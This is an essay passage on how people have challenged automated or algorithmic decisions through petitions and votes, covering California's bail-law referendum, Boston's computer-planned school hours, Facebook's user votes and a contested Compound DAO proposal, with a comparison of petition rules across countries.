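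On 16 January 2019 the Secretary of State's office announced that the petition had qualified. This put SB 10 on hold until the November 2020 election, so cash bail remained in use for at least 13 months after the law was due to end it. Senator Robert Hertzberg, the law's main sponsor, complained that the bail companies could keep making money during the delay. Supporters of the law called bail a $2 billion industry. If that meant annual revenue, the petition cost about half a day's revenue, and the companies had good reason to pay for it even if they expected to lose the vote.

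On 3 November 2020, 56.41% of voters rejected the law, which appeared on the ballot as Proposition 25. The committees against it had raised $11.3 million, and the top ten donors to the main committee were bail businesses, their owners, or companies that insured or supplied them. Supporters of the law lost despite raising more, $15.3 million, including $5 million from John Arnold and $6 million from Steven and Connie Ballmer. Money still got the question onto the ballot and delayed the law.

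### Different reasons for the same no vote

David Quintana, a lobbyist for the bail agents, was frank about their motive: "You don't eliminate an industry and expect those people to go down quietly." The campaign instead told voters that "computer-based profiling" was biased against minorities and the poor. The president of the California NAACP, a civil rights organisation, signed the campaign's argument in the voter guide.

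The bail industry had an interest in this argument, but groups that wanted to abolish cash bail had already made it. Human Rights Watch opposed SB 10 two weeks before Brown signed it. California's three affiliates of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also opposed it and called for new legislation to address racial bias in the tools. Both organisations kept their distance from the bail companies. The head of the ACLU of Northern California said the affiliate would not join them to overturn the law, though Ballotpedia lists the ACLU of Southern California among the opponents of Proposition 25.

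Human Rights Watch (2020) recommended a no vote but also opposed the bail industry's efforts to keep the old system. It argued that the tools reproduce the racial bias in police and court records, and that whoever controls a tool can move the cut-off to justify jailing as many people as they want. It also feared that SB 10 would let judges order detention with no option for release in nearly every felony case, whereas cash bail at least required them to set an amount.

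The bias could arise if police patrolled one neighbourhood twice as heavily as another where people behave the same way. More of its residents would have arrest records, so the tool would rate them as riskier. More would also be rearrested while awaiting trial, so the tool's predictions would look accurate, and a test of accuracy alone could not expose the bias. But judges who set cash bail read the same records, and cash bail also penalizes people for being poor. The objection is therefore a stronger argument for some other reform than for keeping bail.

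Human Rights Watch wanted the law to require release for most misdemeanours and lower-level felonies, guarantee everyone else a fair hearing, and exclude risk tools. Voters did not have that option in 2020. They could either accept the tools or keep cash bail, at least for the time being.

Suppose 45% of voters want cash bail, 35% want SB 10, and 20% want neither cash bail nor scores. If the last group votes no, SB 10 loses with 65% against it, although 55% of voters wanted to end cash bail. The vote totals don't show whether a similar majority existed in California or most voters simply preferred cash bail. A counter-proposal on the same ballot, as in Switzerland, would have let voters make their preference clear.

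### More risk scores, and cash bail as well

The vote repealed SB 10 but did not ban risk tools. PPIC, a research institute, reports that 49 of California's 58 counties were already using them alongside bail around that time. While the law was on hold, the 2019–20 state budget set aside $75 million for pilot projects in 17 courts, partly to "validate and expand the use of risk assessment tools", according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Programs Released More Defendants Before Trial, Decreased Rearrest Rates*.

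All 58 county courts now use them. The Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026) counts 191,381 risk reports in the year to June 2025. In the same period people left jail before trial in these ways, not counting Los Angeles, which had no data to report:

| Type of release | People |
|---|---|
| Signed a promise to appear, at the jail | 132,072 |
| Paid bail | 82,389 |
| Released by a judge who had a risk report, without monitoring | 44,256 |
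| Released by a judge who had a risk report, with monitoring | 22,506 |

So more people were released by paying bail than by a judge who had a risk report. Californians who voted no to protect cash bail largely got what they wanted, but the tools spread to every county despite the people who voted no because they distrusted the scores.

The voters' rejection of SB 10 did have some effect. A tool's score now goes to a judge as advice, whereas under SB 10 it would have had direct consequences before any judge was involved. Another law, SB 36, requires agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish the studies, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*. But a veto blocks only actions that require the vetoed law. If the operator of an automated government lost a vote on a new scoring rule, it could introduce nearly the same tool through the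 budget or a software update, unless the rules barred it from using any such score without the voters' consent.

Changes to cash bail have since come from the courts. In March 2021 the California Supreme Court ruled in Kenneth Humphrey's case that judges could not use bail to jail people merely for being poor. A 2024 report from the UCLA School of Law found no evidence that the ruling had reduced bail amounts or the number of people in jail before trial. Researchers found that judges often set a high sum, said they had considered the defendant's ability to pay, and maintained that nothing less would suffice.

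The court went further on 30 April 2026 (The Marshall Project, *Did the California Supreme Court Just Remake the State’s Bail System?*, 2026). Gerald Kowalczyk, a homeless man with more than 60 earlier convictions, had used a credit card he found on the ground to buy a $7 cheeseburger. A risk tool put him in the highest category. A judge set bail at $75,000, then refused to lower it and revoked it, and Kowalczyk spent six months in jail. The court held that most accused people have a right to release before trial, that bail must be within their means, and that prosecutors who want to keep someone in jail must show that the case fits one of a few exceptions. The ruling is closer to what Human Rights Watch wanted than either choice on the 2020 ballot, though it leaves the risk tools in place. A prosecutor in the county that charged Kowalczyk said he was waiting to see how the ruling worked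 in practice.

### The Boston timetable

Boston's public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, so that one bus could serve several schools in a morning. Three schools that each need one busload can share a bus if their start times are staggered, but they need three buses if they all open at 8:30. In 2016 the district spent $120 million on 650 buses, more than a tenth of its budget.

The staggered hours suited few people. Nearly three-quarters of secondary schools started by 8:00 a.m., although research links early starts to poor sleep and worse health in teenagers. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00 p.m., and in winter many went home in the dark.

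Moving one school's hours affects the buses of others, so nobody could easily work out what a better timetable would cost. With three possible times for each of 125 schools, there are 3¹²⁵ timetables, a number with 60 digits. In 2017 the district held a contest for software to plan bus routes and school hours. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won it. Their program could calculate the bus costs of a timetable, and they then worked with officials to add other aims. A simplified version of the score it had to minimise would be

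bus costs + a × (teenagers who start early) + b × (young children who finish late) + s × (hours by which pupils' days move)

Here a, b and s are weights. The real model also accounted for pupils with special needs and fairness between racial groups. Officials considered the aim behind s, but the law professor Ellen Goodman reports in The Regulatory Review that they told the School Committee other goals had taken priority over "minimizing overall change in the system". If s is zero, moving a school's start time by two hours adds no penalty for the change itself.

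The district had held 17 community meetings and received more than 10,000 responses to a survey, in which most people preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30. Officials learned from these what people wanted in general, but parents could not try out the model or see how it would affect their own child's school.

On 6 December 2017 the School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, unanimously approved the new policy for the following autumn. Families saw the list of times the next evening. By the district's figures, the share of secondary schools starting after 8:00 a.m. would rise from 27% to 94%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 p.m. would fall from 33% to 15%. Overhauling routes and hours might have saved up to $15 million a year. The plan required 84% of schools to change their hours.

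Seventeen schools would open at least two hours earlier. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* describes two of the schools affected. At the Mendell elementary school, lessons would end at 1:55 instead of 4:10, so a five-year-old with two working parents would need hours of extra care. The Henderson school, which teaches disabled children alongside others, would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. One of its pupils, a three-year-old with a feeding tube, already took almost two hours to get ready. The district had promised to make exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils, and parents could not understand why it had changed Henderson's hours. The district suggested options such as after-school programmes and transfers to another school, but did not offer to rerun the model for a single school.

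### Fifteen days of protest

An online petition had more than 4,500 signatures within three days and nearly 9,000 the following week, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered*. About 200 opponents attended a School Committee meeting, some with signs reading "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets". Five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. One of them, council president Michelle Wu, said that no school's start time should move by more than an hour from one year to the next, and promised to vote against the schools' budget if the plan went ahead.

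Superintendent Tommy Chang first paused the plan and called ten more public meetings, then withdrew the new hours on 22 December. Chang said in a letter, printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, that the schedule would have achieved its academic goals but had disrupted families more than officials intended.

Many parents supported later starts for high schools, as did the civil rights groups that opposed the plan, and most critics had not asked for the old timetable back. Wu's one-hour limit was a possible compromise. But any early bus runs that high schools gave up had to go to other schools, unless the district paid for more buses. Officials therefore could not keep the later high school starts and drop the rest of the plan without finding more money or accepting a weaker result. Petitions against an optimiser's objectives will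 often run into this problem, because removing the one effect that signers object to changes the plan's other effects, and nobody can tell by how much until someone runs the model again.

The district did keep the software's bus routing plan, which cut nearly 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year.

### Who or what had failed

Many protesters blamed the algorithm. On the day of the withdrawal, Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, and Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts argued in a newspaper article that people shouldn't blame the algorithm for doing what officials had asked. They blamed the city's political process for choosing the wrong priorities.

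Goodman puts more weight on consultation. In The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, she argues that families needed to see the trade-offs and try the model before the city settled on a plan, and that those who lost out needed a way to appeal. She also accepts that the change may have been too large for too many people, however well officials explained it.

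The evidence suggests that the problem lay mainly in the aims. The software followed officials' instructions, and it could have produced a less disruptive plan if they had given more weight to stability. Better explanations might have won over some parents, but families would still have needed someone to collect their children at 1:55. Consultation mattered because officials could have used it to learn, before the vote, how much disruption people would tolerate, which they did not learn by asking parents for their favourite start time.

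A later project in San Francisco supports this view. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes how Delarue, Martin and Zhen Lian worked with the city's school district on a model that officials could adjust as they went along. The district changed the hours of all 133 schools in 2021, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). Two of the three MIT researchers thus succeeded there with similar mathematics but a different way of setting the aims. This doesn't prove that the same approach would have worked in Boston, where parents may have had more to lose.

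### Whether the petition protected privilege

*What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (Ito, 2018) describes how Ito changed his mind about the protest after meeting the MIT team. The turning point was a photograph of the protesting parents, nearly all of them white, in a district where only about 15% of families were white. The MIT team had also noticed that most critics at the School Committee meeting came from wealthier areas. Ito came to think that a plan designed to be fairer had failed because it took good school hours away from privileged families, while the families who stood to gain probably paid less attention.

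The old hours were unequal. White pupils were the only racial group whose most common start time was between 8:00 and 9:00, and 39% of them started then. Under the new plan, about 54% of every major racial group would have started in that hour. Withdrawing the plan also hurt people who had not protested. The teachers' union pointed out that it was bad news for schools that finished after 4:10 and for families who had welcomed later high school hours.

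But a photograph of one meeting cannot show who signed the petition. By the district's own measure, white pupils as a group would also have gained, which does not fit a simple account of white families defending their advantage. Families of any race had the most reason to protest if their school had good hours and was about to lose them.

Organisations representing the people the plan was supposed to benefit also opposed it. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston NAACP, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice and a community council from East Boston said the plan would disproportionately harm families of colour. The NAACP explained that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with fixed hours, and less able to pay for care after an early finish. In one neighbourhood, after-school care for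 two children cost more than $700 a month. The civil rights groups were concerned with who could cope with the change, which the district could not learn from measuring whether each group would get an equal share of good start times.

The petition preserved a timetable that favoured white pupils, but the evidence that it succeeded only because privileged people wanted to keep their advantage is weak. An independent body that publishes the likely effects of a change on each group should include the burden of the transition as well as the final result. It should also reach the people who would benefit, who may not know that they would lose those benefits if the change were stopped.

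### Legal force and political pressure

The bail petition automatically suspended the law, so it would have worked even against a government that ignored public opinion. The companies that profited from bail fees were able to use this process, while the people with the most at stake, those in jail because they could not pay, had no comparable way to do so. The companies also gained from the delay whatever the result of the vote. A shorter wait would have reduced that gain. California held the vote almost 22 months after the petition qualified, and a special vote within six months would have come before the law was due to take effect.

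In Boston, each official who backed down had something to lose. The mayor faced elections and appointed the School Committee. The council voted on the schools' budget, and Chang, the superintendent, needed the support of both. Chang left six months later, and by the end of 2018 the council was holding a hearing on whether voters should elect the committee, according to Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All*.

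Without those people, the 9,000 signatures would have had no effect. The operator of an automated government would not face an election. It might still respond if an elected body controlled its budget or could end its contract, as Wu's threat suggests. But politicians act fastest for people who are numerous, organised and able to fill a public meeting. Parents all over Boston learned on the same evening that school hours were about to change. A benefits system that slightly underweights disability would affect fewer people, at different times, and many of them might never find out that a weight was the cause. They would need a way to trigger a review that does not depend on political pressure.

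Both petitions also left the old arrangement in place, with cash bail in California and unequal school hours in Boston. This was possible because the bail companies were still in business and the schools still had their old timetable. After ten years of automated administration, there may be no earlier system to return to, or only an old version of the software that no longer fits current law. A veto on new objectives would therefore need to specify which system runs in the meantime and set a deadline for a replacement. Without a deadline, people who wanted a different reform could wait as long as the Californians who voted against both cash bail and risk scores.

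## Votes inside digital systems: Facebook's quorum and Compound's tokens

The bail companies and the Boston parents petitioned governments about software, but two digital systems have included votes in their own rules. From 2009 to 2012, the social network Facebook promised to follow its users' votes on changes to its terms if enough of them took part, but too few ever did. Compound, a lending service that runs as software, carries out its voters' decisions automatically. In 2024, one such decision nearly moved $24 million into a vault controlled by the group that had proposed it.

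### Three votes at Facebook

In February 2009 Facebook gave itself the right to keep using people's information after they had left the site. It withdrew the change after 150,000 users joined a protest group, according to EPIC's *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012), and then offered users a say in future changes. Under the rule quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Facebook (Un)Rocks The Vote*, Facebook would hold a vote if more than 7,000 users posted a "substantive comment" on a proposed change, and the result would be binding if more than 30% of active users voted. Active users were those who had logged on in the previous 30 days, as Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos explain in *A Democracy called Facebook*.

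Facebook held three votes, the first without waiting for comments.

| Vote | People who voted | Share for the new rules | Votes needed to bind Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | about 600,000 | 74% | about 60 million |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 13% | about 270 million |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 12% | about 318 million |

The new rules took effect every time. In 2009, when voters supported them, Facebook said it would ignore the 30% requirement and treat the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). The Associated Press (2009) reported that Facebook also said it would consider a lower requirement for later votes. The requirement was still 30% for the June 2012 vote. Facebook treated that result as advisory and adopted the changes that voters had rejected, according to the Benton Institute's *Results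 of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*.

The last vote was about the voting system itself, because the new rules abolished it. They also let Facebook share data with companies it owned. Of the 668,872 people who voted, 589,141, or 88%, wanted to keep the old rules. Facebook had about 1.06 billion active users, so a binding result needed

0.30 × 1,060,000,000 = 318,000,000 votes

The turnout was 0.06%, more than 317 million votes short. Each person who voted would have had to bring along about 474 others.

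### An easy trigger and an unreachable quorum

The 7,000 comments amounted to 0.0035% of Facebook's users in 2009 and 0.0007% by the end of 2012. eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* points out that as the site grew, the comments became easier to collect and the turnout harder to reach. The comment threshold was a fixed number and the quorum was a percentage of users, so the gap between them widened, as it has in Italy. Because the quorum was out of reach, commenting gave users at most a chance to advise the company.

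Getting enough comments also required a campaign. Only two of the 11 proposals open to comment received 7,000 comments, according to Engelmann and colleagues. In June 2012 the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems helped reach that number by setting up a website to mobilise commenters.

When Facebook's vote missed its quorum, the company's change went through, whereas in Italy the existing law stays in force if too few people vote. Facebook users who stayed away were therefore in effect supporting the company. An automated government's operator would gain the same advantage if its new objectives took effect whenever turnout was low.

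Facebook gave two reasons for ending the votes. Writing for the company, Elliot Schrage (2012) argued in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* that the 7,000-comment rule encouraged quantity over quality. Many comments were copies of a standard text, and some made false claims about copyright, but Facebook could have fixed this fault in the trigger by counting signatures instead of comments. The second reason was that the company had become answerable to regulators since 2009. In *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, Schrage listed privacy audits under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, another audit by the Irish data protection authority, and oversight by the US stock market regulator. Regulators can make a company obey the law, but they don't ask which lawful policy its users would prefer.

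As early as March 2009, Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues called the system "democracy theatre" in *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme*. They noted that Facebook would choose the options, decide who counted as active and control how prominently it advertised the ballot. It could also keep proposing changes until users tired of voting. Frazier (2024), in *Imagining a Roadmap to User-Led Governance of Meta*, thinks the company set a low threshold for triggering votes and a high quorum to look fair without giving up control.

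Poor publicity probably kept turnout down. Schaeffer (2012), in *Your Voice–Your Vote?*, complained that in June only the 2 million people who followed a special page were notified of the vote, and that they had to compare two long documents without a summary. In December Facebook sent emails and put notices in news feeds, as Schrage reported in *Our Site Governance Vote*. Some users told the company they had found the email in a spam folder after voting closed. Voters could also only accept or reject the whole package, so somebody who liked the new message filters but wanted to keep the vote could not say so.

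But better publicity might not have been enough. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Facebook Isn't–and Shouldn't Be–A Democracy*, accepts that some minimum turnout is needed to stop pranksters and small groups from taking over. He estimates that fewer than 1% of users read a site's privacy policy, which made 30% at least 30 times too high. Even a 1% quorum would have required 10.6 million votes in December 2012, almost 16 times as many as people cast. Goldman thinks most users would rather have good settings and a rival site to move to than a vote. People under an automated government would have to leave the country to find an alternative.

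Facebook users had done better in 2007 without formal rights, when the company backed away from Beacon, a marketing scheme, after 50,000 of them signed a petition, EPIC notes. More than ten times as many, 589,141, voted in December 2012 to keep the old rules, and they lost. The two disputes differed in other ways, but the quorum may have helped Facebook in the second one, because the company could point to the billion users who had not voted.

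### What turnout quorums do to turnout

A reasonable argument for taking turnout into account is that when few people vote, the result is weak evidence of what everyone else wants. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026), a paper that uses votes on the blockchain network Polkadot, derives a decision rule from this idea. Under this rule, the lead a proposal needs depends on the turnout and the time left to vote, so a lead that is large enough at high turnout may be too small at low turnout.

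The number of voters matters less than how they came to vote, though. People angry about a change are more likely to look for the ballot, so Facebook's 668,872 voters were not a random sample of its users. If they had been, the 88% result would have been accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point. Facebook could have checked whether other users agreed with the voters by asking a few thousand of them at random.

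A quorum can also give opponents a reason not to vote. In an example from the *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, 48% of the electorate supports a proposal, 5% opposes it and 47% will not vote. With a 50% quorum, the proposal passes if the opponents vote, because turnout is 53%, but fails if they stay at home, because turnout is only 48%. Italy's governing parties used this tactic successfully in 2025.

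*Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2010) examined all referendums held between 1970 and 2007 in the countries that then made up the EU. It found that a turnout quorum increased abstention by more than ten percentage points. Countries with quorums may differ from the others in ways that also affect turnout, but the finding is supported by a laboratory experiment (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2015), in which quorums made supporters of the status quo much more likely to boycott a vote.

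The experiment also tested an approval quorum, which requires a minimum number of votes in favour. This quorum also discouraged participation, but significantly less. Opponents cannot defeat a proposal under this rule by staying at home, because their votes never count towards the minimum. The Venice Commission generally advises against both kinds of quorum but accepts an approval quorum for matters of fundamental constitutional significance, which might well include an automated government's objectives.

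### How Compound carries out a vote

Compound, which lets people lend and borrow digital currencies without a bank, has an approval quorum. It runs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public record kept by many computers). Compound is governed by a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose rules are computer code that token holders can vote to change. There are 10 million Compound tokens, called COMP, and anyone can buy them.

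A Compound proposal contains the code that will run if it passes. It might change the formula for interest rates or the limits on risky loans, so voters directly set the numbers that the software uses. Compound's documentation describes the procedure:

1. Somebody with at least 25,000 votes, from their own tokens or from holders who have delegated votes to them, submits a proposal. A person with only 100 COMP can publish a draft, which becomes a proposal once it has attracted 25,000 votes.
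2. After a two-day review, the software records how many votes each participant has.
3. Voting lasts three days, with one vote per token.
4. The proposal passes if it has a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour.
5. The approved code waits two days in a program called a timelock.
6. Anyone can then run the code, and no official has to agree.

The whole process takes at least a week. The 25,000 votes work like a signature threshold, except that supporters count in proportion to their holdings. In July 2024, when a token cost about $48, one person could have met the threshold with $1.2 million. The proposer can cancel a proposal any time before the code runs. Others can cancel it only if the proposer's votes have fallen below 25,000. A "pause guardian" can switch off some lending functions in an emergency, but the documentation gives it no power to cancel a proposal.

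### Proposal 289

In 2024 a group called the Golden Boys wanted Compound to invest 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, in their product goldCOMP. Their leader was a large investor known only as Humpy. Two earlier proposals, on 6 May and 19 July, had failed, according to Blockworks. The third, Proposal 289, passed on Sunday 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636.

The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reports that a small group led by Humpy had bought large numbers of tokens on the open market. The votes in favour came from less than 7% of all COMP. Opponents lost by 48,555 votes. Buying that many votes would have cost about $2.3 million, but tokens bought after the software recorded the voting weights would not have counted.

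Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, said the group's persistence could make this a "governance attack". Humpy replied that a trust arrangement prevented anyone from stealing the money. The trading firm Wintermute disputed this, because only a wallet controlled by the Golden Boys could send the funds back. One of the five people named as controlling that wallet said he had not known about the vote but would be surprised if the others meant any harm. The group had also followed Compound's rules, which let people buy votes. Compound's code cannot distinguish an investor with an unpopular idea from an attacker.

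Opponents had two days before anyone could run the code. They quickly drafted defensive proposals, including Proposal 290, which was meant to give the community more time to react in future. But a new proposal takes at least a week, and Unchained's *Compound Governance Attackers Agree to Cancel Proposal in Exchange for Staking Product* notes that these measures would not have stopped Proposal 289. The only practical way to stop it was to persuade the proposer to cancel it.

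By 30 July the two sides had agreed that Humpy would withdraw the proposal and Compound would consider paying 30% of its market reserves each year to holders who locked up their tokens, in proportion to the amount locked up. The DAO would control the new product, according to CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024). Humpy missed the first deadline to withdraw but then endorsed the plan. The Block reported in *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024) that public blockchain records showed the transfer had been cancelled.

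The truce kept the $24 million under the DAO's control, but Humpy gained an offer that would benefit large token holders most. As with California's qualified initiatives, a measure about to take effect gave its sponsor leverage in negotiations. Humpy had reached a similar settlement before, a "peace treaty" with another DAO, Balancer, after a long dispute in 2022.

### How few holders are enough

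Compound votes usually depend on very few people. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that about three voters, on average, held most of the votes cast on a Compound proposal. Holders must register their tokens before they can vote, and by September 2025 they had registered only 19% of all COMP. The quorum of 400,000 COMP, which is 4% of all tokens, was therefore about 21% of the registered ones.

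Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, measured how many participants it takes to meet a quorum. They ranked each DAO's delegates, the people who vote with their own tokens or those of others, from largest to smallest. They then found the smallest number k for which

votes of the k largest delegates ≥ quorum

If the quorum is 400,000 votes and the three largest delegates have 250,000, 120,000 and 60,000, all three are needed to meet it, so k is 3. In October 2026 the typical k was 1, and in about two-thirds of the DAOs where the researchers could calculate k, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone. Across 52 DAOs, the largest delegate held a median of 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest held 98%.

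A delegate who can meet the quorum alone may still lose the vote, and these figures don't show that anyone has abused that position. They may also understate the concentration of voting power, because one person can control several delegate accounts. But in a DAO where one delegate can meet the quorum, reaching it is not evidence of wide support.

### Why square roots do not stop rich voters

Some designers have tried to limit large holders' influence with a formula. Under one version of quadratic voting, a holder's votes equal the square root of their tokens. A holder with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes, only ten times as many as a holder with 100 tokens.

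The formula fails if one person can pose as many, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A holder who divides 10,000 tokens equally among 100 accounts has 10 votes in each, or 1,000 altogether. Opening accounts costs money, but Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, prove that ordinary fees don't solve the problem. Let a be the attacker's budget in tokens, c the cost of setting up and voting with one account, and x the tokens left in each account. The attacker can afford a ÷ (x + c) accounts, so the total number of votes is

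a × √x ÷ (x + c)

This is highest when x equals c, which gives

a ÷ (2√c)

If the fee c for each account is one token, 10,000 tokens buy 5,000 accounts with one token and one vote each, while an honest holder with a single account gets 100 votes. Doubling the budget doubles the votes, so voting power is again proportional to wealth. A higher fee reduces the votes per token but doesn't change this proportionality. The proof covers any formula based only on each account's balance.

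The researchers applied their model to ten recent Compound proposals. With one vote per token, matching all the votes cast would have cost an average of $11.6 million. If each holder's votes had equaled the square root of their tokens, it would have cost about $6,400, because the formula shrinks the votes of honest large holders, while an attacker can avoid it by splitting tokens among many accounts. This assumes that other holders would not respond by splitting their own tokens or voting in larger numbers, but the gap is so wide that a moderate response would not close it.

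Bennett and colleagues suggest checking that each voter is a separate person, or requiring a second vote by tokens. Identity checks work only if buying false or borrowed identities costs more than the attacker would gain. A country with a sound electoral register already has most of what it needs for these checks.

Citizens differ from token holders in other ways. Pahari and colleagues compare tokens to company shares, which usually carry both a vote and a claim to money. Nobody can buy 7% of an electorate on an exchange, and a secret ballot makes it hard to check whether a bribed voter voted as agreed. But token holders have a financial reason to avoid harming the system. COMP fell by nearly 7% after Proposal 289 passed and rose by 5.6% after the truce, so the value of Humpy's tokens was at stake. A holder who dislikes a decision can also sell, while citizens remain bound by theirs. People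 who borrow through Compound without owning COMP have no vote, like the foreign residents affected by Swiss initiatives.

### Giving a delay some use

Because Compound executes approved proposals automatically, nobody there can quietly weaken them. This avoids the problem Swiss campaigners faced after 2014, when Parliament implemented their immigration article without its quotas. But without a built-in delay between the vote and its implementation, people have no time to discover that a small group has captured the vote, or that the measure does something its supporters did not expect.

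The second danger is real because DAO voters approve code that few of them can read. In May 2023 an attacker submitted a copy of an earlier proposal to Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of digital payments, with a self-destruct routine hidden in it, and then drained treasury funds. Under an automated government, a ballot paper might describe an update as giving more weight to disability when the code also changed how the system treats income. Independent engineers would need time to run the update and compare its effects with the description.

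A delay helps only if somebody can act before it ends. Madhwal and colleagues point out that a timelock alone will not stop an unsafe action from eventually taking effect. For voters to correct the action themselves, the delay must last longer than a second vote. Compound's delay was two days, while a new proposal needed at least seven. An emergency repair to a lending service may not be able to wait that long, but a government's objectives seldom need to change within a week, so its delay could be a month or more.

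The alternative is to let a court or council cancel the change. That is faster, but it gives a few people a veto over the voters, and if the operator held that veto, every binding vote would become advisory again. A safer rule would let an independent body suspend an approved change only for stated reasons, such as a mismatch between the code and the ballot text, and require that body to put the corrected version to a new vote by a fixed date.

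## What the cases share, and a trigger worked through with numbers

The table sets out nine ways in which people have challenged a government, a company or a program, and where each one fell short.

| Case | Threshold, as a share of those eligible | Time to collect | Who checks | Force of the outcome | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss popular initiative | 1.8% of voters | 18 months | Communes check signatures, Parliament checks content | Binding | Parliament carried out the 2014 immigration article without its quotas |
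| Californian initiative | About 2% of voting-age citizens for a law, 3% for the constitution | 180 days | Counties and courts | Binding | Few groups can afford the signatures |
| Californian veto of the bail law | About 1.4% of voting-age citizens | 90 days | Counties and courts | Suspends the law until a binding vote | Risk scores spread anyway |
| European Citizens' Initiative | 0.2% of the population | 12 months | National authorities check signatures, the Commission checks content | A reply with reasons | The Commission may refuse everything |
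| Italian repeal referendum | 1% of voters | 3 months | Town halls confirm signers, the Constitutional Court checks content | Binding if half the electorate votes | Opponents win by staying at home |
| Venezuelan recall, 2004 | 20% of voters | 4 days | Electoral council | Binding | New rules during the count, then reprisals |
| Boston school hours | None | 15 days | Nobody | None in law | Worked only because officials feared voters |
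| Facebook's terms | 0.0007% of users in late 2012 | Facebook's comment period | Facebook | Binding if 30% of users voted | Nobody could reach the quorum |
| Compound | 0.25% of tokens | No set period | The software | Automatic | A small group bought enough votes |

The threshold explains little by itself. Facebook and the EU set very low ones, but Facebook gave signers a vote they could not win, and the EU gave them only a reply. Authorities seem more willing to make petitioning easy when petitions have little effect. Compound is the exception, since holders of 0.25% of the tokens could force a binding vote, and one group used this to seek $24 million. Venezuelans met a much higher threshold, 20%, in four days.

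Who controls each stage matters more. Switzerland's Parliament wrote the law implementing an article it had opposed, the Commission screens petitions addressed to itself, and Facebook set the quorum for votes on its own rules. Italy and California don't fit this pattern. Italy's court is independent, but the quorum let the governing parties win by discouraging people from voting. In California the problem starts with the price of signatures, before officials have much say.

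### Who may refuse a petition

*Beyond the Reach of the People* (Moeckli 2025) compares 57 national instruments in 33 European countries, including direct initiatives, agenda initiatives and petitions to block or repeal laws. For direct initiatives, the number of signatures required ranges from 0.56% of the electorate in Portugal to 13.5% in Armenia, and the time allowed to collect them ranges from 15 days in Croatia to 540 in Switzerland.

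The chance of refusal varies even more. Over the past 30 years Switzerland has declared about 1% of its direct initiatives inadmissible, and Hungary 93%. Hungary's election commission checks initiatives against a long list of forbidden subjects before anyone may sign, while the Swiss Parliament checks them against a very short list after signatures are collected. Moeckli cautions that legal culture may explain part of the gap.

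Some of these rules would block petitions about software. In Hungary a proposal must be clear to legislators as well as voters, and the supreme court refused a petition to close all shops on Sundays on the grounds that voters could not foresee every effect on daily life. Latvia's election commission has held that even a clearly worded initiative may fail if it sets a goal without a mechanism for achieving it. People who petition against a trained model can usually say how it should behave but not how to retrain it, so Latvia's rule would exclude most of them.

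Public finance is the most common forbidden subject, excluded from 29 of the 57 instruments. Slovenia adopted its ban to protect financial stability. Moeckli calls such bans paternalistic and notes that members of parliament face the same temptations as voters when they decide on taxes and spending. An automated administrator that weighs cost against other aims could describe almost any petition as financial, so its admissibility check should not reject petitions on that ground.

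Most often, parliament judges whether a petition's content is allowed, and in 14 of 24 cases nobody can challenge its decision in court. Moeckli would have courts or independent election commissions decide instead, before anyone signs, because politicians may hesitate to refuse a petition that has become popular. The Swiss Parliament rejected an early check because it would waste effort on initiatives that would never gather enough signatures. A court ruling early in the collection would largely meet both concerns.

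### Signature requirements in German towns

In Germany, the share of voters who must sign a local petition changes at certain population thresholds. Towns just above and just below a threshold should otherwise be similar, so any jump in the number of petitions there probably comes from the rule. Arnold and Freier (2015), in *Signature requirements and citizen initiatives*, estimate from this comparison that lowering the requirement by one percentage point makes a petition 8 to 10 percentage points more likely in a given town and year. A town that had a petition one year in ten would then have one about one year in five.

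This is good evidence that the signature threshold matters, but it covers only the number of petitions, not their value. It also doesn't show how far a country should lower the threshold. A cut of one percentage point reduces petitioners' work by a tenth if the threshold starts at 10%, but by half if it starts at 2%.

Making petitions easier also changes policy. *The effect of direct democracy* (2017), a study of all Bavarian municipalities from 1980 to 2011, found that easier signature and quorum rules raised local tax rates and shifted the burden from property taxes towards business taxes, which fewer people pay. American states with the initiative, by contrast, taxed and spent less than states without it. The direction of the effect seems to depend on what local voters want and whom they can tax to fund it.

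### Oregon's panels of voters

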